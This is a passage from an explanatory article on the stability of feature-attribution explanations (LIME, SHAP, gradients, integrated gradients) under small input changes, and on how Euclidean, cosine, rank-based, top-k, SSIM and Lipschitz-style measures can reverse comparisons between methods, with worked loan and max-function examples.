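# Stability of explanations under small input changes, and how the choice of distance measure affects the result

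## What stability of an explanation means and how two explanations are compared

In machine learning, an explanation of a model's prediction is stable if it changes little when the input changes little. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and a program that explains the model's predictions lists low income as the main reason, followed by a short time in the current job. The applicant then corrects a ten-dollar typing error in the income, and the model's output hardly changes. If the program now lists the applicant's postcode as the main reason, the explanation was unstable, and the applicant has reason to doubt both lists.

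A stability test changes the input slightly, then measures how far the new explanation is from the old one. This requires a distance measure, which is a rule that turns two explanations into one number for how different they are. It is called a similarity measure if higher numbers mean "more alike". Measuring the change is harder than it looks because there are many such rules and they often disagree.

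The terminology is also unsettled. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the formulas that machine learning papers use for properties of explanations, and found that what one paper calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) collected 362 publications that propose automatic ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Few of the metrics come with a threshold that separates good scores from bad ones.

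### Feature attribution

Most research on stability concerns feature attributions. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to one prediction, so the attribution for a model with d features is a list of d numbers. A feature may be a column in a table, a word in a text or a pixel in an image (for images, people usually display the numbers as a heatmap). A negative number generally means that the feature counted against the prediction. Four explanation methods appear often in this literature.

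The simplest explanation is the gradient. For each feature, it gives the slope of the model's output, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes by a tiny amount. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that the slopes of a linear model such as f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ are its weights. Every input to a linear model therefore gets the same explanation. In a neural network, the slope varies from point to point, sometimes sharply.

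Integrated gradients averages the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image. Each feature's attribution is its average slope multiplied by its value in the input minus its value in the baseline. The attributions add up to the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, and a different baseline generally gives a different explanation.

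LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many perturbed copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. The simple model's coefficients are the attributions. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same input can give different attributions. Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, remarks in passing that LIME "is known to be unstable".

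SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. A feature's attribution is the average change in the model's output when that feature joins those already present, taken over all the orders in which the features could join. The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so many implementations use only a sample of them. Models usually cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP also needs a rule for handling absent features. One rule fills the gap with values from reference data, and another takes the average output given the features that remain. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that these two rules give the same result only when the features are independent of one another. Their survey concludes that every attribution method relies on such assumptions.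 This is one reason to be careful when comparing the stability of different methods, since their attributions do not all measure the same thing.

### Changed inputs, reruns and changed models

Two explanations can differ for several reasons, and only one of them is instability in the sense used here.

A test of stability under input changes keeps the model and the explanation method fixed and changes the input slightly. The change, or perturbation, may be random noise, or it may come from a search for the small change that most alters the explanation. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) describes a search for the perturbation with the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. The starting image was one that a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, labelled a bull mastiff. The perturbed image was mostly indistinguishable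 from the original to the human eye, and the model gave it the same label with almost the same probability (0.7308 against 0.7307), but the gradient heatmaps were remarkably different. Such a search finds the worst case near an input, which may be far from the typical one. Subhash and colleagues warn that a few isolated points can determine a worst-case score even where the explanation varies smoothly everywhere else.

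One way to test stability is to run the method again on the same input. According to the online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, this check matters only for nondeterministic methods. Gradients pass it trivially, but LIME may not. Some researchers calculate the share of runs that give identical explanations, and others measure the distance between the explanations. Differences between runs can easily distort a test of how explanations respond to small input changes. If the LIME explanations of two neighbouring inputs lie 0.2 apart, but two runs on the same input also lie 0.2 apart on average, the test has found no effect of the perturbation. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the difference between reruns first or by fixing the random seed.

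Two explanations can also be compared when the input stays the same and the model changes, and here a large difference between them can be the desired result. Adebayo and colleagues took trained image classifiers, replaced the learned weights with random ones layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. An explanation of what a model has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. The heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient, stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. A similarity score near 1 is therefore a failure in this test, although it would be a good result in a test of changed inputs.

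Some frameworks require matching explanations for two models that both work well and give the same prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues disagree, and I think they are right. Different models can arrive at the same output by different internal reasoning, much as two doctors can reach the same diagnosis by different routes, and faithful explanations of the models would then differ.

Their review therefore limits consistency to reruns and excludes agreement between models. But it groups small input changes and tampering with the model under "continuity", so readers of that literature have to check which one a score refers to. DFKI lists changes to the explanation method's own settings, such as the number of samples, as a separate test.

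### Why people want stability, and why it is not enough

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two arguments for stability. The first is that an explanation meant to hold around a point should stay roughly constant near it. The second is that only a stable explanation can stand in for the model when someone wants to predict what it will do in a small neighbourhood of that point.

Instability is also a practical concern, according to Subhash and colleagues, because people tend to assume that an explanation for one case applies to similar cases, and they may act on that assumption. An attacker could also exploit instability by making an invisible change to a medical scan that moves the highlighted region away from a tumour without changing the diagnosis.

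Stability is easy to achieve. A method that returns (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for every input to a four-feature model is perfectly stable under every perturbation and distance measure, but its output contains no information about the model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) states formally that a trivial constant explanation minimises sensitivity to the input. A stability score is therefore meaningful only alongside evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Yeh and colleagues measure faithfulness by changing the input substantially, using the attributions to predict the change in the model's output, and averaging the squared error of that prediction.

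A faithful explanation of a function that changes quickly may have to change quickly too. In the bull mastiff example, the model's output was nearly the same for both images, but its slope was different. The gradient is by definition that slope, so the method made no error in giving different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be when the model is erratic depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model probably wants to see every influence on the output, including background noise. Someone trying to understand the thing being modelled needs the aspects that the model uses consistently, so the explanation may need to be even more stable than the model.

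### Measures that compare the numbers

Euclidean distance, the most familiar choice, is the square root of the sum of squared differences between two lists of attributions. Zero means the explanations are identical, and there is no upper limit. The distance depends on scale, so it can be large even when one explanation is exactly twice the other and every proportion is the same. Researchers therefore often rescale both lists first, for example so that each sums to one. Euclidean distance does not directly measure changes in ranking, and a swap between two nearly equal features changes the distance very little.

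Differences in scale make it hard to compare explanations from different methods. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) avoids comparing raw scores because LIME keeps only ten features by default, and the scores on such a short list tend to be higher.

Cosine similarity multiplies the two lists feature by feature, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both lists (the square root of each list's sum of squares). The result runs from −1 to 1 and ignores scale, so doubling either list leaves it unchanged. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) rejects cosine for lists with many entries because random vectors of that size are nearly at right angles, which puts their cosine close to zero. This objection seems weak, since two unrelated explanations should score near zero. A bigger problem arises when all the attributions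 are positive. Two lists of many independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, which a reader could mistake for substantial agreement.

Pearson correlation avoids that problem by subtracting each list's average before computing the cosine. Unrelated lists then score about zero on average, even if all the attributions are positive. But Pearson is insensitive to a constant offset as well as to scale, so adding 0.1 to every attribution doesn't change the score. With both cosine and Pearson, a few very large attributions can determine the score, and the many small ones hardly affect it.

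### Measures that compare the order

Rank correlation throws away the numbers and keeps only the ordering of the features. Spearman's rho takes the difference between each feature's two ranks, squares it, and adds up the squares:

ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of squared rank differences) / (d(d² − 1))

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of features and checks whether both explanations put the pair in the same order. With C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite order, and no ties,

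τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho both run from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for the same order, and both average zero for unrelated orderings. Both ignore the size of the gaps in importance between features, but rho penalizes large changes in rank more heavily because it squares them. Suppose the last of ten features jumps to first place and pushes the others down by one. In a second case, the top three features reverse their order, as do the next three and the three after that. Each case puts nine of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, so tau is 0.60 both times, but rho is 0.45 for the long jump and 0.85 for the local reshuffling. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Kendall's tau for individual explanations, where single swaps matter, and Spearman's rho for overall trends.

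Before ranking features, a researcher has to decide whether to keep the signs of their attributions. *Uncertainty Gating* ranks features by absolute size, so a feature that counted strongly for a prediction and then equally strongly against it keeps its rank. This choice can reverse the conclusion about whether an explanation changed. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with scrambled models, integrated gradients heatmaps still visibly resembled the originals, and the rank correlation of absolute values reflected this. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

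Rank correlation also gives the bottom of the list as much weight as the top. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) criticizes Kendall's tau and Spearman's footrule, which sums the absolute rank differences, for this. Swapping the first and second features changes the score as much as swapping the 99th and 100th, though few readers will look at the latter. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 50,176 pixels are ranked, and if most of them have attributions near zero, the order of those pixels is mostly noise.

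### Measures that compare the top of the list

Top-k intersection measures the share of the k most important features that two explanations have in common. It ignores the order within the top k and everything ranked below it, so a feature that slips from place k to place k + 1 counts the same as one that falls to last place.

Measured stability can depend heavily on whether the comparison covers all features or only the most important ones. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) tests a feature-scoring method on synthetic vehicle data by resampling the rows 100 times. This differs from changing a single input, but the arithmetic of the comparison is the same. Kendall's tau was 0.22 over the full list of features, which suggests little agreement between the rankings. The eight most important features were the same every time, however, with a tau of 0.98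 among them, so nearly all the reordering was in the middle and tail of the list.

The Jaccard index divides the number of features that two top-k lists share by the number that appear in either list. If s is the top-k intersection, the Jaccard index is s / (2 − s), so for a fixed k the two measures always rank pairs of explanations in the same order. Their values differ, though. A Jaccard index of 0.5 means that the explanations share two thirds of their top k features. Rank-biased overlap compares the rankings at successive depths, continuing past the top k, and gives each depth less weight than the one before.

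Interpreting a top-k score requires knowing the chance level, which is the score that two unrelated explanations would reach on average. If one explanation's top k features were picked at random from all d features, each feature in the other explanation's top k would have a probability of k/d of being among them, so the expected share in common is k/d. An intersection of 0.5 is therefore strong agreement for the top 1,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, where the chance level is about 0.02, but no better than chance for the top five columns of a ten-column table, where the chance level is also 0.5.

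### Position in an image

None of the measures so far depends on the positions of the features, so shuffling the pixels of both heatmaps in the same way leaves every score unchanged. A bright spot that moves by one pixel can therefore affect the score as much as one that moves to the opposite corner.

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from image processing, does use position to some extent. It compares the average brightness of two images (μ and μ′), their variances (σ² and σ′²) and their covariance (cov):

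SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2cov + C₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂))

The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. Software usually computes the formula in small windows across the image and averages the results, so each window's result depends on a group of neighbouring pixels. If two windows have the same mean and variance, the formula approximately equals their Pearson correlation. Unlike Pearson correlation, SSIM also falls when one heatmap is brighter or has more contrast than the other.

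SSIM compares heatmaps only within each window, so a highlight that moves outside the window still counts as lost. Blank areas can also inflate the score. Where both heatmaps are close to zero, the constants dominate the formula and the window scores nearly 1. Two heatmaps that highlight different small objects on an empty background can therefore get a high SSIM, mostly because their backgrounds match.

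### One example, two verdicts

These measures can give different answers about which of two explanation methods is more stable. Suppose both methods explain a loan decision with a = (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05), for income, time in the job, existing debt and postcode. After a small change to the application, one method gives b = (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and the other gives c = (0.60, 0.13, 0.17, 0.10).

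| Measure | a and b | a and c | Nearer to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (lower is closer) | 0.23 | 0.09 | c |
| Cosine similarity | 0.94 | 0.99 | c |
| Pearson correlation | 0.91 | 0.98 | c |
| Spearman's rho | 1 | 0.8 | b |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.67 | b |
| Top-2 intersection | 1 | 0.5 | b |
| Jaccard index of the top 2 | 1 | 0.33 | b |

The first three measures use the sizes of the attributions. In b, the attribution for income falls by a third, from 0.60 to 0.40, which accounts for most of the Euclidean distance. In c, the attribution for income is unchanged and the other changes are small.

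The remaining measures compare only the order of the features. All four features have the same rank in b as in a. In c, time in the job and existing debt have swapped ranks, because their values changed from 0.20 and 0.15 to 0.13 and 0.17. The gaps between the two features are small, but a ranking ignores the size of a gap. A single swap also has a larger effect when there are few features. Swapping two neighbours lowers Kendall's tau from 1 to 0.67 with four features, but only to 0.96 with ten.

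The two groups answer different questions, so neither is wrong. For an auditor who wants to know how heavily the model relied on income, b is the worse result because the figure fell from 0.60 to 0.40. An applicant whose refusal letter lists the two main reasons would get the same letter under b but a different one under c.

Either group of measures can also mislead. An explanation of (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22) has the same order as a, so it scores a perfect 1 on all four order-based measures, even though it gives no feature much more weight than any other. c's cosine of 0.99 does not show that the second reason in the letter has changed. c's top-2 score of 0.5 is exactly the level expected by chance for two features out of four, although it looks like half agreement.

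On the same data, a benchmark would rank the method behind c as the more stable of the two if it used Euclidean distance, but the less stable if it used Spearman's rho.

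## Change in explanation divided by change in input

A distance of 0.09 between two explanations means little if the applicant's income doubled in between, and rather more if it rose by ten dollars. The measures above compare only the explanations, so they miss this difference. In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and taking the largest ratio over all inputs near the one in question:

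L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

E(x) is the explanation of input x. The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both Euclidean distances. A score of 5 means that, for some nearby input, the explanation changes five times as much as the input. The usual name, local Lipschitz score, comes from calculus, where a function is Lipschitz if this ratio stays below some fixed number everywhere. The 2018 score looks only at nearby inputs because very different inputs need not have similar explanations.

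Some inputs, such as the type of offence in a court record, cannot change by a tiny amount. For these, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola choose x′ only from test examples within a fixed distance of x. This version is easy to compute, but it misses any instability between the examples. Neither version requires the model to make the same prediction for x and x′.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not give an ideal value for the score and use it only to compare methods. These comparisons still need care, because the score, like Euclidean distance, depends on the scale of the attributions.

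### The 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven explanation methods: LIME, SHAP, the gradient, integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output back through the network in shares) and occlusion (which blanks out parts of the input and records how the output changes). They searched for the worst nearby input with an optimiser that chose each new candidate based on the earlier ones. They allowed 200 tries per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slow.

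On tabular data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared only LIME and SHAP. For one example from the Boston housing data, with a random forest as the model, the worst nearby input that the search found for each method gave a ratio of 6.98 for SHAP and 18.17 for LIME. On COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, they used a logistic regression and about 600 real test examples. The worst pair had a ratio of 3.63 for SHAP and 0.67 for LIME, which reversed the order of the two methods. The cause of the reversal is unclear because the data, the model and the version of the score all differed between the two tests.

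They also added random noise to images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The classifier's probabilities barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, sometimes dramatically for LIME and occlusion. When they searched for the worst case on 100 digits, every method was affected, LIME most of all. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute this to LIME scoring patches of pixels in images rather than single pixels. They concluded that methods like LIME, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, are more prone to instability than gradient-based ones.

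Variation between reruns on the same input may account for part of LIME's result, and dividing by a small step magnifies it. A difference of 0.2 between reruns becomes a ratio of about 20 for an input 0.01 away. The paper doesn't report how much explanations differ between reruns. On the other hand, a search with 40 tries is more likely to miss the worst case than one with 200, which would make LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are.

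### A model with a kink

A model whose output is the larger of its two inputs, f = max(x₁, x₂), shows what affects the ratio. The gradient is (1, 0) when x₁ is larger, because the output then equals x₁, and (0, 1) when x₂ is larger.

Moving the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01) raises the output by only 0.01, from 1.00 to 1.01, but switches the explanation from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The explanation changes by a distance of √2, or about 1.41, and the input by 0.02, so the ratio is about 71.

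The score at (1.00, 0.99) is higher still, because the score is the largest ratio and a smaller change in input also crosses the line where the two features are equal. The nearest point on that line is (0.995, 0.995), which is 0.0071 away. An input just past that point has the same changed explanation, which gives a ratio of 200. In general, the score is 2 divided by the gap between the two features, so it grows without limit as the input approaches the line.

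Yeh and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a fixed radius r of the input:

max-sensitivity = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖

A third option, average sensitivity, replaces the largest change with the average change over random nearby inputs. Subhash and colleagues credit it to Bhatt and colleagues (2020) and note that random samples give an unbiased estimate of it.

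The table gives all three scores for the gradient of f, with a radius of 0.1. The average uses inputs spread evenly over the circle of that radius.

| Gap between x₁ and x₂ | Local Lipschitz score | Max-sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.41 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 1.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 1.41 | 0.70 |

The explanation jumps by the same amount in the last three rows. The local Lipschitz score depends mostly on how close the input is to the kink, while max-sensitivity depends on the size of the jump. Average sensitivity also depends on how likely a random change is to cross the kink. All three scores are zero in the first row because the kink lies just outside the radius, so a slightly larger radius would change all of them.

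Kinks like this are common because many neural networks are built from ReLUs, units that compute max(0, z). Yeh and colleagues point out that the ratio can be unbounded for gradient explanations of such networks. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do, and it is easier to estimate by random sampling. In the example, any sample on the far side of the line gives the correct max-sensitivity of 1.41, but finding the correct ratio requires a sample just past the nearest point of the line. A reported ratio for a ReLU network may therefore depend largely on how thoroughly the researchers searched.

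Max-sensitivity cannot exceed the local Lipschitz score multiplied by the radius, so a low score guarantees a low max-sensitivity. The reverse does not hold because, as Subhash and colleagues note, a low max-sensitivity still allows small abrupt jumps.

For the same step, integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) goes from (1.00, 0) to (0, 1.01). The ratio is again 71, because the whole path from the baseline to each input lies on one side of the line. SHAP, with absent features set to zero, goes from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.50, 0.51), a ratio of about 0.8. It changes less because it averages over the two orders in which the features can be added, and whichever is added first gets nearly all the credit.

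SHAP is far more stable here, but whether it is better depends on the question. At (1.00, 0.99), raising x₂ by 0.005 does nothing to the output. The gradient's zero for x₂ is the right answer for someone who wants to know that, and SHAP's 0.495 would mislead them. (Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input also puts a ceiling on the ratio, as *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves.)

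Yeh and colleagues' measurements do not fit the 2018 conclusion well. They multiplied each gradient by the input's difference from a baseline and found a max-sensitivity on MNIST of 0.56 for the gradient, 0.47 for integrated gradients and 0.35 for SHAP. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 1.15, 1.08 and 0.93. SHAP, which queries the model from outside, was the most stable of the three on both datasets. However, the two papers differ in more than the score, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of the measure.

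Worst cases near a kink may also be rare. If the inputs to f are spread evenly over the unit square, only about 2% have a gap below 0.01. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a property called explainer astuteness and links it to the probability that the model is smooth around a point. The theory implies that explanations tend to be locally stable where the model is locally smooth, and the paper tests this on simulated and real data.

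### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the 2018 score treats the model as a black box and assumes that it behaves similarly on similar inputs. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points arranged in circles, then made slightly changed copies of one point. The network put every copy in the same class as the original, but some copies had representations (the values of the hidden units) far from the original's and close to those of the other class. They argue that an explanation meant to describe what the model does should change in such cases.

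They propose three scores, each a maximum over nearby inputs x′ that the model puts in the same class as x:

Relative input stability = max of ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε)

Relative representation stability = max of ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖(h − h′)/h‖, ε)

Relative output stability = max of ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖z − z′‖, ε)

Here e and e′ are the two explanations, h and h′ the hidden representations, and z and z′ the logits (the model's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities). The divisions inside the bars are feature by feature, so each numerator measures percentage changes in the attributions. This removes the problem of scale, since doubling every attribution leaves the percentages unchanged. The small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

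Agarwal and colleagues also include the same-class condition when they restate the 2018 score, although the original formula does not have it. Citing later work, they add that the score, which is a ratio, should be close to 1. The 2018 paper says that no single value is ideal. A target of 1 also makes little sense because the ratio depends on the scale of the attributions.

Measuring change in percentages gives more weight to the least important features. In the loan example from the previous section, the attribution for postcode doubles from 0.05 in a to 0.10 in both b and c. This accounts for 68% of the squared percentage change between a and b, and 88% between a and c. An auditor would probably care most about the drop in the attribution for income from 0.60 to 0.40, but it contributes less than 8% of the change between a and b.

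If an attribution is exactly zero, its percentage change is undefined. The constant ε does not help, because it protects only the bottom of the fraction. This happens in the max example, where the explanation starts at (1, 0). Any software that computes the score has to add a rule of its own, and the rule can determine the result:

| Treatment of the zero attribution | Relative input stability for the step from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.01) |
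|---|---|
| Leave the feature out | about 50 |
| Replace the zero with 0.001 | about 50,000 |
| Replace the zero with 0.000001 | about 50 million |

Zeros are common. LIME gives no weight to features outside its short list, and a gradient is zero for any feature that the model ignores locally. Inputs can be zero too, for example in a yes/no column, and then the percentage change in the input is also undefined. Two published values of relative stability are therefore comparable only if both are reported with the rule used for zeros.

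With the zero left out, the three scores differ greatly for the same step. Relative input stability is about 50. The output changes by 0.01, so relative output stability is 100. A network can compute the larger of two positive numbers as x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), with x₁ − x₂ and x₂ as its hidden values. The hidden value x₁ − x₂ goes from 0.01 to −0.01, a change of 200%, so relative representation stability is only 0.5. The explanation changed because the network switched from one feature to the other, and only relative representation stability accounts for that switch.

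Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods, plus random attributions as a control, on three tabular datasets, German Credit, COMPAS and Adult (income records). The models were logistic regressions and small neural networks. For each dataset and model, they drew 100 test points and made 50 slightly changed copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was most stable under the representation and output versions, on average 12.7% ahead of the others.

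The median scores were always lower under relative input stability than under the other two versions. Each version divides by a different quantity, so lower scores do not mean that the explanations were more stable in that respect. Only comparisons between methods under the same version are meaningful.

### Comparing only where the predicted class stays the same

The same-class condition excludes some of the data, which the 2022 formulas do not show. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) report how many inputs meet this condition in their benchmark, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS). They also drop the division by the change in the input. Their perturbations include rotating an image, which changes almost every pixel but leaves the content the same, so pixel distance would be a poor measure of how much the input changed.

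FASS applies five perturbations: a rotation by 15 degrees, a shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression. It discards any pair of images for which the model's top class changes. For each remaining pair, it compares the heatmaps using SSIM, Spearman's rho and the Jaccard index of the top 100 values out of 150,528 (three colour values per pixel). The composite score is the unweighted average of the three measures, with rho rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

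The tests covered about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO (photographs of everyday scenes), with four image classifiers and four explanation methods. The methods included GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients, and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from one of the network's last layers.

On average, 34.5% of pairs passed the filter for noise and 30.9% for rotation, but only 1.0% for compression, 0.8% for brightness and 0.1% for the shift. The rates were low partly because the classifiers were poorly matched to two of the datasets. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar kept the 1,000 ImageNet classes for CIFAR-10, which has its own ten classes, and gave the COCO models a new final layer without fine-tuning them. When a model's choice of class is almost arbitrary, a small change to the input can easily change it.

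Some of the survival figures also contradict each other. The paper reports an average of 63.3% for ImageNet over all models and perturbations, but the highest rates reported for each perturbation, on any dataset, average only 41%. It also reports that the smallest surviving group had 553 pairs, yet no more than 0.6% of pairs survived the shift in any setting, which is about 240 of ImageNet's 40,000 images. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, but it remains true that a filter can remove most of a test set without the final score showing it.

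The results for ImageNet were as follows, with rho converted back to its usual scale.

| Method | SSIM | Spearman's rho | Jaccard index, top 100 | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Grad-CAM leads on every measure, but the order of the other methods depends on the measure. LIME beats GradientSHAP on rho and beats both GradientSHAP and integrated gradients on the Jaccard index, but its low SSIM puts it last in the composite. Rescaling rho makes weak agreement look stronger. Integrated gradients has a rescaled value of 0.60, which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe as moderate, but unrelated heatmaps would score 0.50.

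They also conclude that geometric changes disturb explanations more than changes in brightness or noise, with composite scores of 0.50 and 0.56 respectively. They note that this mainly compares rotation with noise, because so few shifted or brightened images survived. FASS also compares the heatmaps pixel by pixel without rotating the second one back, so a heatmap that follows the object perfectly as it turns still loses points.

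### When the class stays but the probability moves

An unchanged predicted class is weak evidence that the model still behaves the same way. Suppose a two-class model has the logit 100 · max(0, x₁ − 0.97) + 0.2 · x₂ and predicts "yes" when the logit is above zero. At (1.00, 1.00) the logit is 3.2 and the probability of "yes" is 0.96. At (0.96, 1.00) the logit is 0.2 and the probability is 0.55. The pair passes the filter because the class is the same, but the gradient of the logit changes from (100, 0.2) to (0, 0.2), and the most important feature changes from x₁ to x₂.

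The model lost nearly all its evidence for "yes", which came from x₁, and the explanation correctly shows that x₁ no longer has an influence. Every measure in FASS would still count this change in the explanation as instability. The filter also drops pairs it should keep, such as one whose probability slips from 0.501 to 0.499, although the model's output hardly changed.

A shift in probability can change the size of the attributions even when the order of the features stays the same. In a logistic regression, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the weights. If p falls from 0.95 to 0.55, every attribution grows about fivefold. This growth doesn't affect rank correlation or cosine similarity, but it produces a large Euclidean distance.

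So filtering on the class is not enough. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge this and suggest also excluding pairs whose probability changes by more than a set amount. They left this step out because it requires choosing a threshold, and they call its effect on the scores an open question. Relative output stability needs no threshold because it divides by the change in the logit. It is 1 / 3, or 0.33, for the pair above and 100 for the max example, where the explanation flipped and the output barely changed.

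The images that pass the filter are also not a random sample. They are probably the ones on which the model was most confident, and each perturbation leaves a different set. Comparing explanation methods is safer than comparing perturbations, because the filter depends only on the model and all four methods are tested on the same pairs.

### A score with a replaceable distance

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, leave the choice of distance open. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) starts from the drift Δ, which is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after small random changes, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

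ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

The distance can be any non-negative function, although the theorems require one that behaves like an ordinary distance. Separate versions of the index cover input noise, redundant features, model updates, shifts in the data and successive moments in time. The version for input noise is a rescaled form of average sensitivity.

That scale makes scores look more comparable than they are. At the kink of the max function, about half of all random changes cross the line, so the drift is 0.71 by Euclidean distance and the ERI is 0.59. With one minus cosine similarity as the distance, the drift is 0.5 and the ERI is 0.67. If the software gives the attributions as percentages, the Euclidean drift is 71 and the ERI falls to 0.01, although the explanation is the same.

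Sengupta and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on brain recordings, smartphone motion data, Norwegian electricity demand and CIFAR-10. On the brain recordings, the drift under input noise was 0.997 for integrated gradients, 0.949 for SHAP and 7.07 for random attributions. They state that their own method, MCIR, has zero drift everywhere by construction.

The results table warrants caution because it includes a drift of −0.29 for SHAP after model updates, which is impossible for an average of distances. It also shows random attributions drifting less over time than integrated gradients (0.004 against 0.024 on the brain recordings), even though the text calls the random baseline extremely unstable.

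According to the paper, a high index does not make an explanation useful. A constant explanation scored a perfect 1 over time, but the features it ranked highest explained none of the variation in the target. The gradient multiplied by the input scored only 0.21 over time, but its top features explained 87% of that variation.

Sengupta and colleagues tested whether the choice of distance matters by recomputing the index with Euclidean, cosine and Wasserstein distance. Wasserstein distance measures how much importance has to move, and how far, to turn one explanation into the other. The ranking of the methods stayed nearly the same, with a Spearman's rho of at least 0.92. They conclude that the qualitative patterns are robust to the choice of distance.

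This check is weaker than it looks. With eight methods, a rho of 0.93 still allows three pairs of neighbours to swap places, and very stable or very unstable methods at the ends of the ranking raise rho. More importantly, all three distances use the sizes of the attributions, and none compares only their order or only the top-ranked features. In the loan example, where a is the original explanation, Euclidean distance gives an ERI of 0.81 for the method that produced b and 0.92 for the method that produced c. With one minus Spearman's rho as the distance, the scores are 1.00 for b and 0.83 for c, which reverses the ranking.

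## Attribution maps of image classifiers, scored pixel by pixel and with tolerance for small shifts

Most viewers will see the same explanation if a thin bright line on a dog's ear in a heatmap shifts by one pixel, but a different one if the line jumps to the grass behind the dog. Top-k intersection and rank correlation don't measure how far the line has moved, yet the best-known experiments on unstable heatmaps relied on them.

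### Searching for an image with a different heatmap

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for altered images that look unchanged to a person and keep their predicted class but get a very different heatmap. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly, and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference image and works back through the network to divide the difference in output among the input pixels.

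The researchers made all attributions positive and rescaled each heatmap to sum to one, so that a search could not succeed just by making the whole heatmap brighter. They then ran three kinds of search. The top-k search lowers the importance of the k pixels that mattered most in the original heatmap. The mass-centre search moves the heatmap's centre of mass, the average position of its pixels weighted by importance, as far as possible. The targeted search increases the importance of a region chosen in advance. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the highlight from the truck to a cloud above it. Each search took 300 small steps and kept the image with the largest change among those the model still assigned to the original class. For comparison, they also changed every pixel by the full amount, up or down at random.

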